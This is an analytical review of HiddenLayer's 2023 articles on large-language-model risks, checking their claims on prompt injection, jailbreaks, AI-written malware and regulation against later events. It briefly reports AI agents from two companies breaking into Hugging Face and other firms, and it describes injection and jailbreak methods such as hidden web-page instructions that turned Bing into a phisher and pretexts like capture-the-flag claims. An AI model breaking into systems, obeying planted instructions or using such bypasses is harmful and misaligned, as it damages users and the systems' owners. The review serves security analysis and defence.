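# "The Dark Side of Large Language Models": HiddenLayer's 2023 articles and how their claims have held up

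## The two articles and their argument

In March 2023 the American security company HiddenLayer published a two-part article on the risks of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. *The Dark Side of Large Language Models Part 1* covers security and privacy, including malware, phishing, insecure code and leaked data. *Part 2* covers copyright, false answers, harmful advice and the spread of machine-written text on the web. Both are short pieces for general readers and end with a warning. They report no original experiments and draw instead on other people's demonstrations, news stories and screenshots from the first months of the chatbot boom.

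### Language models and the software around them

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next piece of text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer piece by piece. *Beyond the Safeguards* (2023), an early paper on ChatGPT's security, describes the two stages that training usually has. The model first learns patterns from text in pre-training, and developers then adapt it to a task such as answering questions, which is called fine-tuning.

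HiddenLayer conflated pre-training and fine-tuning when it wrote that a model gives the response with "the highest chance to be correct / desired". This overstates the model's accuracy, because pre-training favours likely text, fine-tuning favours replies that people want, and neither guarantees a true reply. Much of what HiddenLayer complained about in Part 2 stems from this difference between a likely or wanted reply and a true one.

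A prompt is the text a model responds to. Users see only the question they typed, but the prompt usually also includes instructions from the product's developer, and often documents that the software has fetched. HiddenLayer used the term "content filter" broadly, to mean anything meant to stop harmful output. A filter may be training that makes the model decline, a fixed rule, or a second program that checks the request or the reply.

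An LLM-integrated application is software that passes text to a model and acts on the reply, for example by running code, sending mail or opening web pages. It usually reaches the model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. A chatbot that only writes text can mislead its reader, but an application that acts on the text poses a further security risk because it can do damage before anyone reads it.

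In March 2023 most people knew only the first kind. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than four months earlier. Microsoft had just put a chatbot into its Bing search engine, Google was opening its rival Bard, and GitHub's Copilot, built on an OpenAI model, was suggesting code to programmers as they typed. HiddenLayer noted that Google and Microsoft had begun adding models to their office software, and cited a British law firm where 80 percent of people used AI at least once a month. It also observed, correctly for the time, that most models could only generate text. That began to change on March 23, when OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT call outside services.

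### Dates, authors and versions

Part 1 came out on March 23, 2023, according to HiddenLayer's *Eoin Wickens*, an index of that researcher's posts. The article now online has no date. The index lists Part 2 under March 24, which matches the date on the article itself. The text of Part 1 is consistent with a March 23 publication because it describes BlackMamba, a malware demonstration that had become public around March 7, as recent.

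Authorship is less certain, because neither part now has a byline. The index for Wickens lists both parts. The index for a colleague, Marta Janus, lists neither, but it stops in December 2022 and may be out of date. Better evidence for Janus is *Large language models*, a condensed version published by The Enterprisers Project in May 2023. Wickens and Janus both signed it, and it follows the same argument with many of the same examples. Names on the company's site are weak evidence of authorship. An August 2022 post now has Kristin Sestito's byline, but older indexes list it under both Janus and a third researcher, Tom Bonner. Wickens and Janus probably wrote the 2023 articles together, though the direct record covers only Wickens.

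The wording of Part 1 has changed too. Its summary of risks now includes a sentence calling prompt injection "another significant concern". (Prompt injection means untrusted text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's.) Another copy of the article lacks that sentence, and the grammar suggests it was added later, because the next sentence begins with "They", which plainly refers to language models but now follows a sentence about adversaries. The change is small, since both copies contain the same longer passage on prompt injection further down, but it means the summary can't prove how prominent HiddenLayer considered the problem in March 2023.

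Two days before Part 1, the security researcher Kai Greshake published an essay with nearly the same title, *The Dark Side of LLMs*. He made the narrower, more technical argument that LLMs are unsafe until someone finds a way to mitigate injections.

According to SC Media's *How Hidden Layer’s Marta Janus is safeguarding AI from adversaries*, Janus took a master's degree in archaeology and taught herself malware analysis after a virus infected her computer at university in Łódź. She then worked at antivirus companies for more than a decade before becoming a principal researcher at HiddenLayer. The company's *Advancing the Science of AI Security* still lists her.

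Her employer, HiddenLayer, has a stake in the argument because it gains customers when readers come to believe that AI lacks security. The company traces its origin to 2019, when its founders worked at Cylance and attackers found a way to get malicious files past the AI model in a Cylance antivirus product. The founders started HiddenLayer in Austin, Texas, in March 2022 to sell protection for machine learning models. Its products now include a scanner for model files, automated attack testing and software that monitors models in use. This commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence from sources that don't share it, though not a reason to think the claims are false.

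### The warning

In the two articles, HiddenLayer argued that companies and the public had taken up LLMs faster than lawmakers could regulate them or engineers could secure them, so harm was likely unless regulation and security caught up. In the conclusion to Part 2, it wrote that the technology "might soon spin out of control and bring more harm than good".

Part 1 makes the security half of the argument. Criminals can use a model to write malware or phishing emails, users can word prompts to get around its filters, and attackers can inject instructions into its input. Coding assistants can reproduce bad practices from their training code. Providers may store or sell what people type, and a model may repeat personal data or access tokens from its training text.

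HiddenLayer calls the risks in Part 2 "less tangible". A model may copy protected text, absorb bias, invent facts and citations, or give advice that is harmful in the user's circumstances. A chatbot may turn hostile or manipulative, as Bing's did, and bad actors may use one to impersonate people. Machine-written text may also fill the web and degrade later models that train on it.

For most of these risks, HiddenLayer offered one or two cases, which show that something can happen but not how often it happens or how much damage it does. The claim of "more harm than good" depends on both, and neither article tries to add up the harms and benefits. HiddenLayer also sometimes expressed more confidence than its examples supported. For instance, it had "no doubt" that experienced attackers and nation-states were already building LLMs into their operations, but it named none that was doing so.

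### The five measures

Part 2 closes with five things that would reduce the risks. HiddenLayer called for:

- a comprehensive legal framework covering privacy, legal and ethical questions;
- careful checks of training data for bias, misinformation and personal data;
- strong content filters on LLM-based products;
- steps to prevent the copying of trained models, since a copy could run without filters;
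- security evaluation of models for malware, tampering and technical flaws.

Two of these are hard to reconcile with the authors' own account. Part 1 described filters as easy to bypass, so strong filters could hardly offer much protection. By May, in The Enterprisers Project version, Wickens and Janus had settled on the more modest claim that filters are imperative but not bulletproof, and can at least slow down an inexperienced user. They had also become less confident in data checks, writing that at the scale of modern training sets, establishing where text came from and who owns it is a "gargantuan—if not impossible—task".

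The fourth measure already faced a problem when HiddenLayer proposed it, because Meta's LLaMA model had leaked onto file-sharing networks at the start of March 2023. Many developers have since published their models deliberately. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a leaked or published model and train it to stop refusing requests.

The fifth measure concerns malware inside a model, which the article hasn't mentioned until then but which the researchers had worked on before. A trained model is a file of millions of numbers, and Wickens, Janus and Bonner (2022), in *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware*, showed how to hide a malicious program in the least significant bits of those numbers, where the changes barely affect the model's performance. One layer of the small image-recognition model they used had room for 2.4 megabytes. They then exploited a common file format that can execute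 commands on loading, so that opening the model could launch the ransomware. The danger is real, and the measure is sensible for anyone who downloads models from strangers, though it is also the measure closest to what HiddenLayer sells.

The list includes no advice about limiting what an application lets a model do. This is surprising because in Part 1 HiddenLayer had warned against running code from users and predicted that prompt injection would matter more as models gained access to APIs. Wickens and Janus added such advice in May. In The Enterprisers Project version, they told companies to find out whether their model was connected to an API, ran a social media account or dealt with customers unsupervised, and to judge the threat accordingly. They named ChatGPT's new plugins as a reason.

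### Was it a "wild-west"?

The first of the five measures rests on the claim that regulation was missing. In Part 1, HiddenLayer compared the situation to a "wild-west", which was fair with respect to laws written specifically for AI. The EU's AI Act was still a proposal in February 2023, when Schorn (2023) reported in *Machine Learning 102* that some saw it as an upgrade to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

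The GDPR, however, had applied since 2018, and it protects personal data on public web pages as well as in private files. So HiddenLayer was wrong, at least for Europe, to write in Part 2 that no law stopped providers from training on any data that was legal and public. (Copyright raises separate questions.) Within a week of that article, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, in part because it saw no legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model. ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. Wickens and Janus seem to have had this episode in mind in May, when they mentioned countries banning certain LLMs "until proper regulations are in place", but the Italian regulator had acted under the GDPR. Existing laws against fraud and computer misuse also covered phishing and malware, whether a person or a program had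 written them.

By late 2026 the claim no longer holds for the EU. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes how the AI Act took effect in phases, with bans on certain practices from February 2025 and duties for providers of general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT, from August 2025. Providers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission about models they are developing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). National authorities handle most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's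 *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Some of the new rules directly address HiddenLayer's complaints. Part 2 objected that nobody had to disclose the use of AI in producing content, and criticised a mental health service that had sent users AI-written replies without properly telling them. Since August 2, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and AI-generated content has had to carry machine-readable marks, according to the Commission's announcement, reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. HiddenLayer had also warned about "emotional AI", software that claims to read people's feelings. The EU has banned its use in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical and safety purposes.

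It is still uncertain how effective these powers are in practice. The first serious test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and three other firms. Neither 2023 article discussed such an event. In October the EU's AI Office was looking into the break-ins, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

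## Filter bypass and prompt injection

HiddenLayer made two of its most testable claims in a short passage of Part 1 headed "Filter Bypass". It wrote that users could easily get around chatbot filters, and that prompt injection would become "an increasingly consequential attack vector" as models began to work with APIs on a larger scale. The passage treats filter bypass and prompt injection as one problem, but they are different problems with a common cause.

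### Instructions and data in one stream

A developer building a translation service on a language model might write an instruction to translate the following text into French. The software adds the customer's passage to this instruction and sends the model both as a single string. If the passage contains an instruction of its own, the model may follow that instead of translating. Willison (2022) used this example to explain the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and named it prompt injection.

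Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the site's software passes it on to the database. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never reads the text as a command. Willison hoped that model providers could offer the same separation, but by April 2023 he had concluded that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the models then available.

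In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C attributed the difficulty of preventing prompt injection to the way models work. A model predicts the next piece of text from the developer's instruction, the user's request and any web page the software has fetched, all taken together, with no separate place for instructions.

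Developers put markers around the parts of a prompt and train models to rank the developer's words above a stranger's. But training only makes a model more likely to obey the right party; it doesn't enforce the distinction as a database does. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, whose research Willison summarised in June 2026, found that models judge the source of a passage partly by its style, so markers alone don't determine which source a model attributes it to.

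Trained refusals have the same weakness. Training makes a model likely to refuse dangerous requests, but the model's reply also depends on the user's wording. A user may be able to make a refusal less likely by setting the request in a story or describing a chatbot that has no restrictions.

### Two attacks under one name

HiddenLayer described prompt injection as one of the earliest filter bypass techniques. As evidence, it cited the many screenshots of people getting unfiltered replies from ChatGPT or Bing by telling them to disregard earlier instructions or play an actor. Most people would now call these prompts jailbreaks.

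In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants something the developer has forbidden. The harm falls mainly on other people, for example when a criminal gets help with malware. The developer can respond by improving refusal training, adding separate checks on requests and replies, and closing accounts.

Prompt injection is an attack on an application. In the indirect form, the attacker plants text in a web page or an email, and the victim is usually the user, who may never see the text. The attacker doesn't need to ask for anything forbidden. Forwarding a message is a normal task for an email assistant, so an instruction to do it contains nothing for a harmful-content filter to catch, even if it came from a stranger. A defence therefore has to limit what the application will do on instructions from strangers. A company that read Part 1 and only bought a stronger content filter would still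 have been exposed.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) also used "prompt injection" for attacks that get around content restrictions, as HiddenLayer had. Two HiddenLayer researchers, Yeung and Ring (2024), later wrote in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs* that the term originally covered only attacks that combine a developer's trusted prompt with untrusted input. They called the broader use "not entirely correct from the technical standpoint" but too well established to undo. Three weeks before their article, Willison (2024) had complained about people who said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

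### The job bot, the calculator and Bing

Part 1's first named example, an attack on a Twitter bot, is prompt injection in the strict sense. Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs, ran a bot on OpenAI's GPT-3 model that replied positively to tweets about remote work. The software added each tweet to a fixed set of instructions. *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (Ars Technica, 2022) reports that in September 2022 users found that a tweet could override those instructions, and that hundreds of people joined in before the bot shut down. Willison recorded one of the bot's replies: "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work".

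The attack caused only embarrassment, because the bot could only post text. Willison told Ars Technica at the time that the harm from such attacks varies, and that an attack probably doesn't matter if only the person who typed the input sees the output.

Some screenshots circulating in early 2023 seemed to show a chatbot running commands on a computer or scanning its owner's network. HiddenLayer correctly called most of these "smoke and mirrors", a point many commentators missed. A model trained on many records of computer sessions can write a convincing imitation of one, complete with file names and network addresses, without running anything. To find out whether a command ran, one has to look at the software around the model.

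MathGPT, an application hosted on Streamlit, did run code written by a model. Language models of the time were bad at exact arithmetic but fairly good at writing programs, so MathGPT used GPT-3 to turn a user's maths question into Python code, ran the code, and showed the user the result. HiddenLayer wrote that the code was "executed by the model", which is wrong. The model produced only text, and the application ran it.

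The record of the case in AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, supports this. An attacker used prompt injection to make GPT-3 write code of their choosing, and that code accessed the environment variables of the application's host system, where programs often keep settings and passwords. The attacker obtained the application's GPT-3 API key and carried out a denial-of-service attack. MITRE (2023), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, noted that a thief could have used the key to run up charges on MathGPT's account.

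The mistake of saying that the model ran the code matters because it implies that the model's provider had to fix the problem. The application ran the code, so its developers could have isolated the code from the key and limited its computing time, whatever the model wrote. According to AVID, the teams responded by filtering certain prompts and replacing the key. By HiddenLayer's own reasoning that was a weak fix, since it had just told readers that filters are unreliable. HiddenLayer was right about the broader point that the design made it easy for an attacker to run arbitrary code.

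Part 1 gives only one sentence to the most important example, the Bing demonstration by Greshake and colleagues. Microsoft's Edge browser had a sidebar where Bing's chatbot could read the page on screen if the user allowed it. The researchers put instructions in the page's source code, which the chatbot could read but a visitor would not see. In one session, a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then began asking about the user's plans and work. Once it had a name, it offered a link with the name encoded in the address, so clicking it would have sent the name to the attacker.

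The hidden text contained instructions to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but did not specify how. The chatbot came up with the small talk and flattery itself, and kept trying to persuade the user over several exchanges. In another test, it told the user they had won a gift card and urged them to hurry. The researchers also found that Microsoft's safeguards ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but that Bing followed similar text when it came from a web page.

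HiddenLayer's summary that researchers had turned Bing into a scammer to extract sensitive data is fair, but the experiment was small. The researchers used pages on their own computers, played the victim themselves and reported examples without a success rate. They also found that text planted in software packages could influence GitHub's Copilot, but much less reliably once the package was part of a larger program.

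### Are filters still "easily bypassed"?

Filters on large language models were easy to bypass in March 2023. By 2026 this was no longer true of the leading hosted models, at least on the subjects their developers guard most closely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports high refusal rates against a fixed set of jailbreaks on biology, violence and hacking. Other models had written those prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so comparing GPT-6 Astra with its predecessors on this test favors the newer model. A harder test used attackers that adapt over a conversation, and counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the attempts allowed. GPT-6 Astra also beat its predecessors on this test, although OpenAI had kept those attackers out of its training. The tests did not include the separate classifiers that screen requests and replies in the real product.

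Anthropic relies heavily on such outer layers. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

An earlier Fable model prompted a dispute over what counts as a bypass. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew both models from all customers. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. According to Willison, the model refused to review insecure code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and testers then turned the repairs into test scripts by hand. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who assessed the government's report at Anthropic's request, said the model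 was working as intended, because people who defend software need that help. Anthropic called it at most a narrow jailbreak and said other public models could find the same flaws without one.

Moussouris has the better argument on this case, but the case also shows a limit that stronger filters won't remove. The same knowledge serves attack and defence, so a developer has to either refuse some useful work or leave some route open. Anthropic maintained in 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Mythos, meaning one method that unlocks most forbidden subjects. No developer could have claimed nearly as much in 2023, though the claim doesn't extend to models that people can download and retrain.

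### Injection once models could act

HiddenLayer's prediction about APIs has held up better than its remark about filters. Before the end of 2023, MITRE had recorded a case in which a malicious website, read through one of ChatGPT's new plugins, took over a chat session and extracted the conversation's history. Yeung and Ring describe an attack of this kind in which ChatGPT leaked the data as soon as it displayed its reply, whereas the victim in the Bing demonstration had to click a link.

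Workplace assistants widened the opening, because they read material from outsiders while holding an employee's access rights. PromptRiskDB's *Living Off AI* records a demonstration by the security company Cato Networks, from June 2025, against Atlassian's customer-support software. An outsider could submit a support ticket containing instructions, and when an AI agent inside the company later processed the ticket, it could act on them with internal privileges. (An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions.)

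Prompt injection can do more damage in coding agents because they run commands on their users' computers. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a 2026 attack on Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. A user only had to ask the agent to check an outside software library for security flaws. Text planted in the library could then lead the agent to run the attacker's code.

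The possible harm has grown from silly tweets to control of a user's computer because developers connected models to more things, as HiddenLayer expected. These cases are researchers' demonstrations, so they show what an attacker could do but provide little evidence about total losses. David C wrote in December 2025 that there were regular reports of prompt injection in AI systems, but he described a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused as a future possibility.

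### How often attacks succeed

Developers now publish attack success rates, which have fallen a long way. In May 2025 Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 4 resisted injection while operating a computer. According to figures Willison reproduced, the model stopped 71 percent of attacks on its own and 89 percent with added safeguards. Willison was unimpressed, writing that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade".

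Anthropic later tested its browser agent against an adaptive automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0 percent of attacks succeeded. The old safeguards reduced that to 7.6 percent, and new ones reduced it to 1.4 percent. The Decoder reported in 2026 that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8.

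OpenAI's reported failure rates also fell. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 3.77 percent of indirect attacks in August 2026. A month later, OpenAI gave a figure for GPT-6 Astra that works out to 0.21 percent, about one eighteenth of the earlier rate. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models pass them almost perfectly.

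This is real progress, and the 2023 picture needs updating. But a low success rate per attempt can still add up to a high overall risk, because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. At 0.21 percent per attempt, the chance is about 19 percent for 100 attempts and passes 50 percent at about 330.

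Real attempts are not independent, as data on Claude Opus 4.6 show. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against a version that controls a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. If the attempts without safeguards had been independent, that chance would have reached 79 percent after eight. Presumably attacks succeed almost at once in some situations and fail in others however the attacker varies them. The setting matters as much, since all 200 attempts against the same model in a restricted coding environment failed.

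All these rates also depend on the attacker. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train its models against injection and to test them, so the test attacks may resemble the training attacks more than a real criminal's would. If Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2 percent, and real attackers look for attacks the sample left out.

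Claude Code's Auto Mode replaces the usual request for permission before a command with an automatic safety check. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) says that an outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00 percent. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this system and succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small number of tries.

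In December 2025, David C wrote that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. OpenAI said the same month that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Both statements came before the best results of 2026. The training and screening behind those results make attacks rarer, but the model still receives instructions and data in one stream.

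### From checking connections to limiting them

If some attacks will always get through, the harm they can do depends on what they can reach. Wickens and Janus came close to making this point in May 2023, when they advised companies to check what their model was connected to. Writing for The Enterprisers Project, they warned that prompt injection might have seemed inconsequential before, but that models were now starting to run code, call outside services and read people's browser tabs. Their advice is weak because it doesn't say what a company should change once it has found a dangerous connection.

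Current guidance fills that gap. David C tells developers to assume that an attacker who can inject text can use every tool the model can, and to constrain those tools with ordinary software rules that don't depend on the model's judgement. One such rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant processing a stranger's email should be able to do only what the company would let that stranger do. Under this rule, the Atlassian ticket could still have contained instructions, but the agent reading it would have had no internal privileges to misuse.

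David C also recommends logging the model's actions, since an attacker often needs several tries and the failed ones leave traces. Marking outside text as data can lower the success rate. Lists of forbidden phrases do little because an attacker can always reword. Buyers should be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests it may be a poor use for a language model.

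People want an email assistant that can read a stranger's message and then act on it, by checking the calendar or sending a reply. Strict limits that prevent those actions make the assistant much less useful.

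## Malware, phishing and insecure code

Prompt injection requires a victim who runs a model, but in Part 1 HiddenLayer also warned about criminals using models to write malware or fraudulent emails, and about programmers unknowingly accepting insecure code from a coding assistant.

### BlackMamba

HiddenLayer's example of AI-assisted malware was a program that had ChatGPT write new harmful code each time it ran. The article doesn't name the program, but the description matches BlackMamba, which the security company HYAS had demonstrated about two weeks earlier. BlackMamba was a keylogger, which recorded what the victim typed, including passwords and card numbers. The file on the victim's computer contained no keylogging code. When it ran, it requested that code from OpenAI's API and executed the reply in memory without saving it. It then sent the recorded keystrokes to the attacker through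 a Microsoft Teams channel, according to Dark Reading's *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023).

Antivirus products that rely on signatures have trouble with this design, because they check each file for patterns taken from malware that analysts have already seen. BlackMamba's file looks harmless, and the harmful part is different every time, so there is no stable pattern to look for. The security company CyberArk had built a similar program. Its researcher Eran Shimony said of such malware that "you can't really sign them", as reported in IT Pro's *Security experts develop method of generating 'highly evasive' polymorphic malware using ChatGPT*. The network traffic also reveals little, because many legitimate programs contact OpenAI and Teams.

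HYAS called BlackMamba "virtually undetectable" based on a test against one security product, which often raised no alert. HYAS described the product as industry-leading but didn't name it. HiddenLayer wrote more cautiously that existing products "may struggle" and urgently needed to catch up.

SentinelOne, a rival company, disagreed. Its *BlackMamba ChatGPT Polymorphic Malware* argued that every part of the design was familiar. Attackers had long hidden their traffic in trusted services such as Dropbox. The industry had moved beyond signatures partly because of malware that changes its own code, and good products could already detect code that existed only in memory. Such products monitor what a program does while it runs, and a keylogger still has to capture keystrokes and send them somewhere, however a model writes its code.

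HYAS partly concedes this in its *BlackMamba Research Whitepaper*, which describes attackers combining "typically well-detected behaviors in unusual ways". The disagreement was about whether real products would detect the combination, and neither HYAS nor SentinelOne gave much evidence. SentinelOne sells the kind of product that HYAS claimed to have evaded. In a video demonstration on March 16, SentinelOne (2023) had ChatGPT write the malicious code beforehand and packaged it by hand as an ordinary program, so the code didn't change at each run. CyberArk said its own program got past most of the products it tried. SentinelOne was right that the behaviour can be detected, but that doesn't mean a typical company's software would have detected it in March 2023.

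### Scanning for prompts and watching traffic

HiddenLayer proposed scanning program files for harmful prompts and monitoring traffic to model providers for dangerous code. SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, later showed that scanning files can work. Malware that calls a hosted model needs a prompt to send and an API key to identify the account, and its developers usually write both into the file. Both stay the same even when the model returns different code each time.

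Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, in *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, describe a year-long search of VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files. Using rules that recognise the format of providers' API keys, they found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. According to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, most of these were non-malicious leaks, so a key in a file is poor evidence of malware. The team also searched for prompt-like text and used a small language model to judge its intent. This led them to MalTerminal, a Windows program that uses GPT-4 to write either ransomware, which locks a victim's files for payment, or code that gives an attacker remote control.

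MalTerminal probably dates from before early November 2023, because it contains an API address that OpenAI retired then. The researchers said it was probably the earliest malware of its kind, which is plausible only if laboratory demonstrations such as BlackMamba don't count. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it, and it may have been a demonstration or a tool for security testers. eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory* took it to show that adversaries were already experimenting "in real-world contexts", which goes beyond the evidence.

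Scanning for harmful prompts can miss those that look harmless. HONESTCUE, a malware family that Google found in September 2025, has Google's Gemini model write a short program that downloads a file and runs it. Software installers do the same, and nothing in the prompt mentions an attack. The February 2026 issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a series of reports on how attackers use AI, judged that such a prompt was unlikely to be considered malicious out of context. A scanner could instead flag every program that requests runnable code from a model, but it would also flag many legitimate coding tools.

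A key written into the file is also a weakness for the attacker, because the provider can revoke it and cut the malware off. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, is designed to get around this. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and performs the taps and swipes that Gemini returns. The May issue of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) explains that PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a new key or server address at any time. The main prompt is still fixed in the program, so a prompt scan could detect it even if revoking a key doesn't stop it.

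HiddenLayer's other proposal, watching network traffic, only helps if the malware contacts an outside model. PromptLock, ransomware that academics built as a proof of concept, used a model running locally. QUIETVAULT, which steals passwords and access tokens, uses AI tools that the victim has already installed, so its requests may be hard to tell from the victim's own. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) proposes hiding markers in documents to expose malware that submits stolen files to a model for analysis, but this wouldn't work if the malware used a local model.

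Other malware only pretends to use a model. The internet company Akamai found a program that exchanges messages with its operators through a web address ending in the same path as OpenAI's chat service. This would look like another AI application to an administrator skimming the logs. However, the requests lacked the model name, conversation and authorisation key that a normal request includes. Akamai compared them with traffic to 151 such addresses among its customers, all of which roughly followed the usual format. A more careful attacker could copy that format, so companies would do better to list the AI services they use and question traffic to any others. VirusTotal had already marked the file as malicious before Akamai examined it, which gives some support to SentinelOne's view that older methods still catch new malware.

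### From experiments to live attacks

PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025, is the closest counterpart to BlackMamba that was not made by a security company. One version has Gemini rewrite the entire program every hour to evade antivirus software. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) classed it as experimental. Its author had disabled the function that would have updated the program, and Google saw no evidence that it could compromise a victim's device or network.

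In the same month, Google identified APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program poses as an image generator. While the victim makes pictures, it requests Windows commands from a Chinese open-weight model hosted on Hugging Face, runs them without checking them, and sends the attackers the results, which include details of the computer and copies of documents. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation, more than two years after HiddenLayer's warning.

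The model contributed little to PROMPTSTEAL. APT28 could easily have written those commands itself, and presumably wanted mainly to keep them out of the file, where a scanner might recognise them. Other malware gets even less from its model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described samples that query GPT-3.5 for a way to evade detection but do not use the answer. The same malware also requests a pause length of between one and five seconds, and defaults to two seconds if it receives no answer.

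Counts of "AI malware" therefore need some care. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) collected more than 400 samples that involved AI in some way, ranging from malware that merely impersonates an AI brand to programs in which a model directs a series of actions.

### Malware for "anyone that dares to ask"?

HiddenLayer wrote that generative AI could provide "elaborate phishing and malware for anyone that dares to ask for it", and that amateurs were already using it. This was too simple for hosted models, where getting help often took more than asking. In 2025, Gemini refused to help a China-linked hacker find weaknesses in a compromised system, but gave useful help after the hacker claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal hacking competition. An Iranian state-sponsored group posed as students working on a university project.

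These people got past refusals but were not good at using the model. The Iranian group gave Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and the encryption key, and Google Threat Intelligence Group used both to disrupt the campaign. Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* found that early models struggled to create malware from scratch, though criminals could easily use them to rewrite existing malware to make it harder to detect.

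Criminals can buy an AI service instead of getting around a chatbot's refusals themselves, though some of these services aren't what their sellers claim. Xanthorox was advertised as a private, custom-built AI for hacking, but it ran on several jailbroken commercial products, including Gemini.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers, like other users, most often used models for research and troubleshooting. Three months earlier, it reported that it had seen no breakthrough by state-backed groups that fundamentally changed the threat. But Google mainly sees misuse of its own models and intrusions that its Mandiant unit investigates. Its reports probably miss a good deal, because people who run downloaded models on their own computers leave no record with a provider.

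HiddenLayer's prediction that experienced attackers would save time has held up better. A criminal group called TeamPCP used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in less than six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). The group was already experienced. It had been compromising widely used software packages since March and had developed its own malware.

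### Models that find the flaws

Neither of the 2023 articles predicted that models would find and exploit weaknesses in existing software. By the end of 2026 this was a more serious danger than malware that rewrites itself, because a newly discovered flaw can let attackers into systems they couldn't enter before.

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a criminal had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The exploit let an attacker who already had a valid password bypass the second login step on a popular server administration tool. Google inferred the use of AI from the script, which contained textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score. Several criminal groups had planned to use the exploit on a large scale, and Google thinks it may have stopped them by alerting the software's maker.

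The program's developer had written in an exception that contradicted the login rule. The exception didn't make the program crash, and many automated tools look for flaws by feeding a program strange input until it crashes, or by tracing data into dangerous functions. Noticing this flaw requires understanding what the rule was for. Google Threat Intelligence Group argues that leading models are good at this kind of reading, though they still struggle with the complicated permission systems of large companies.

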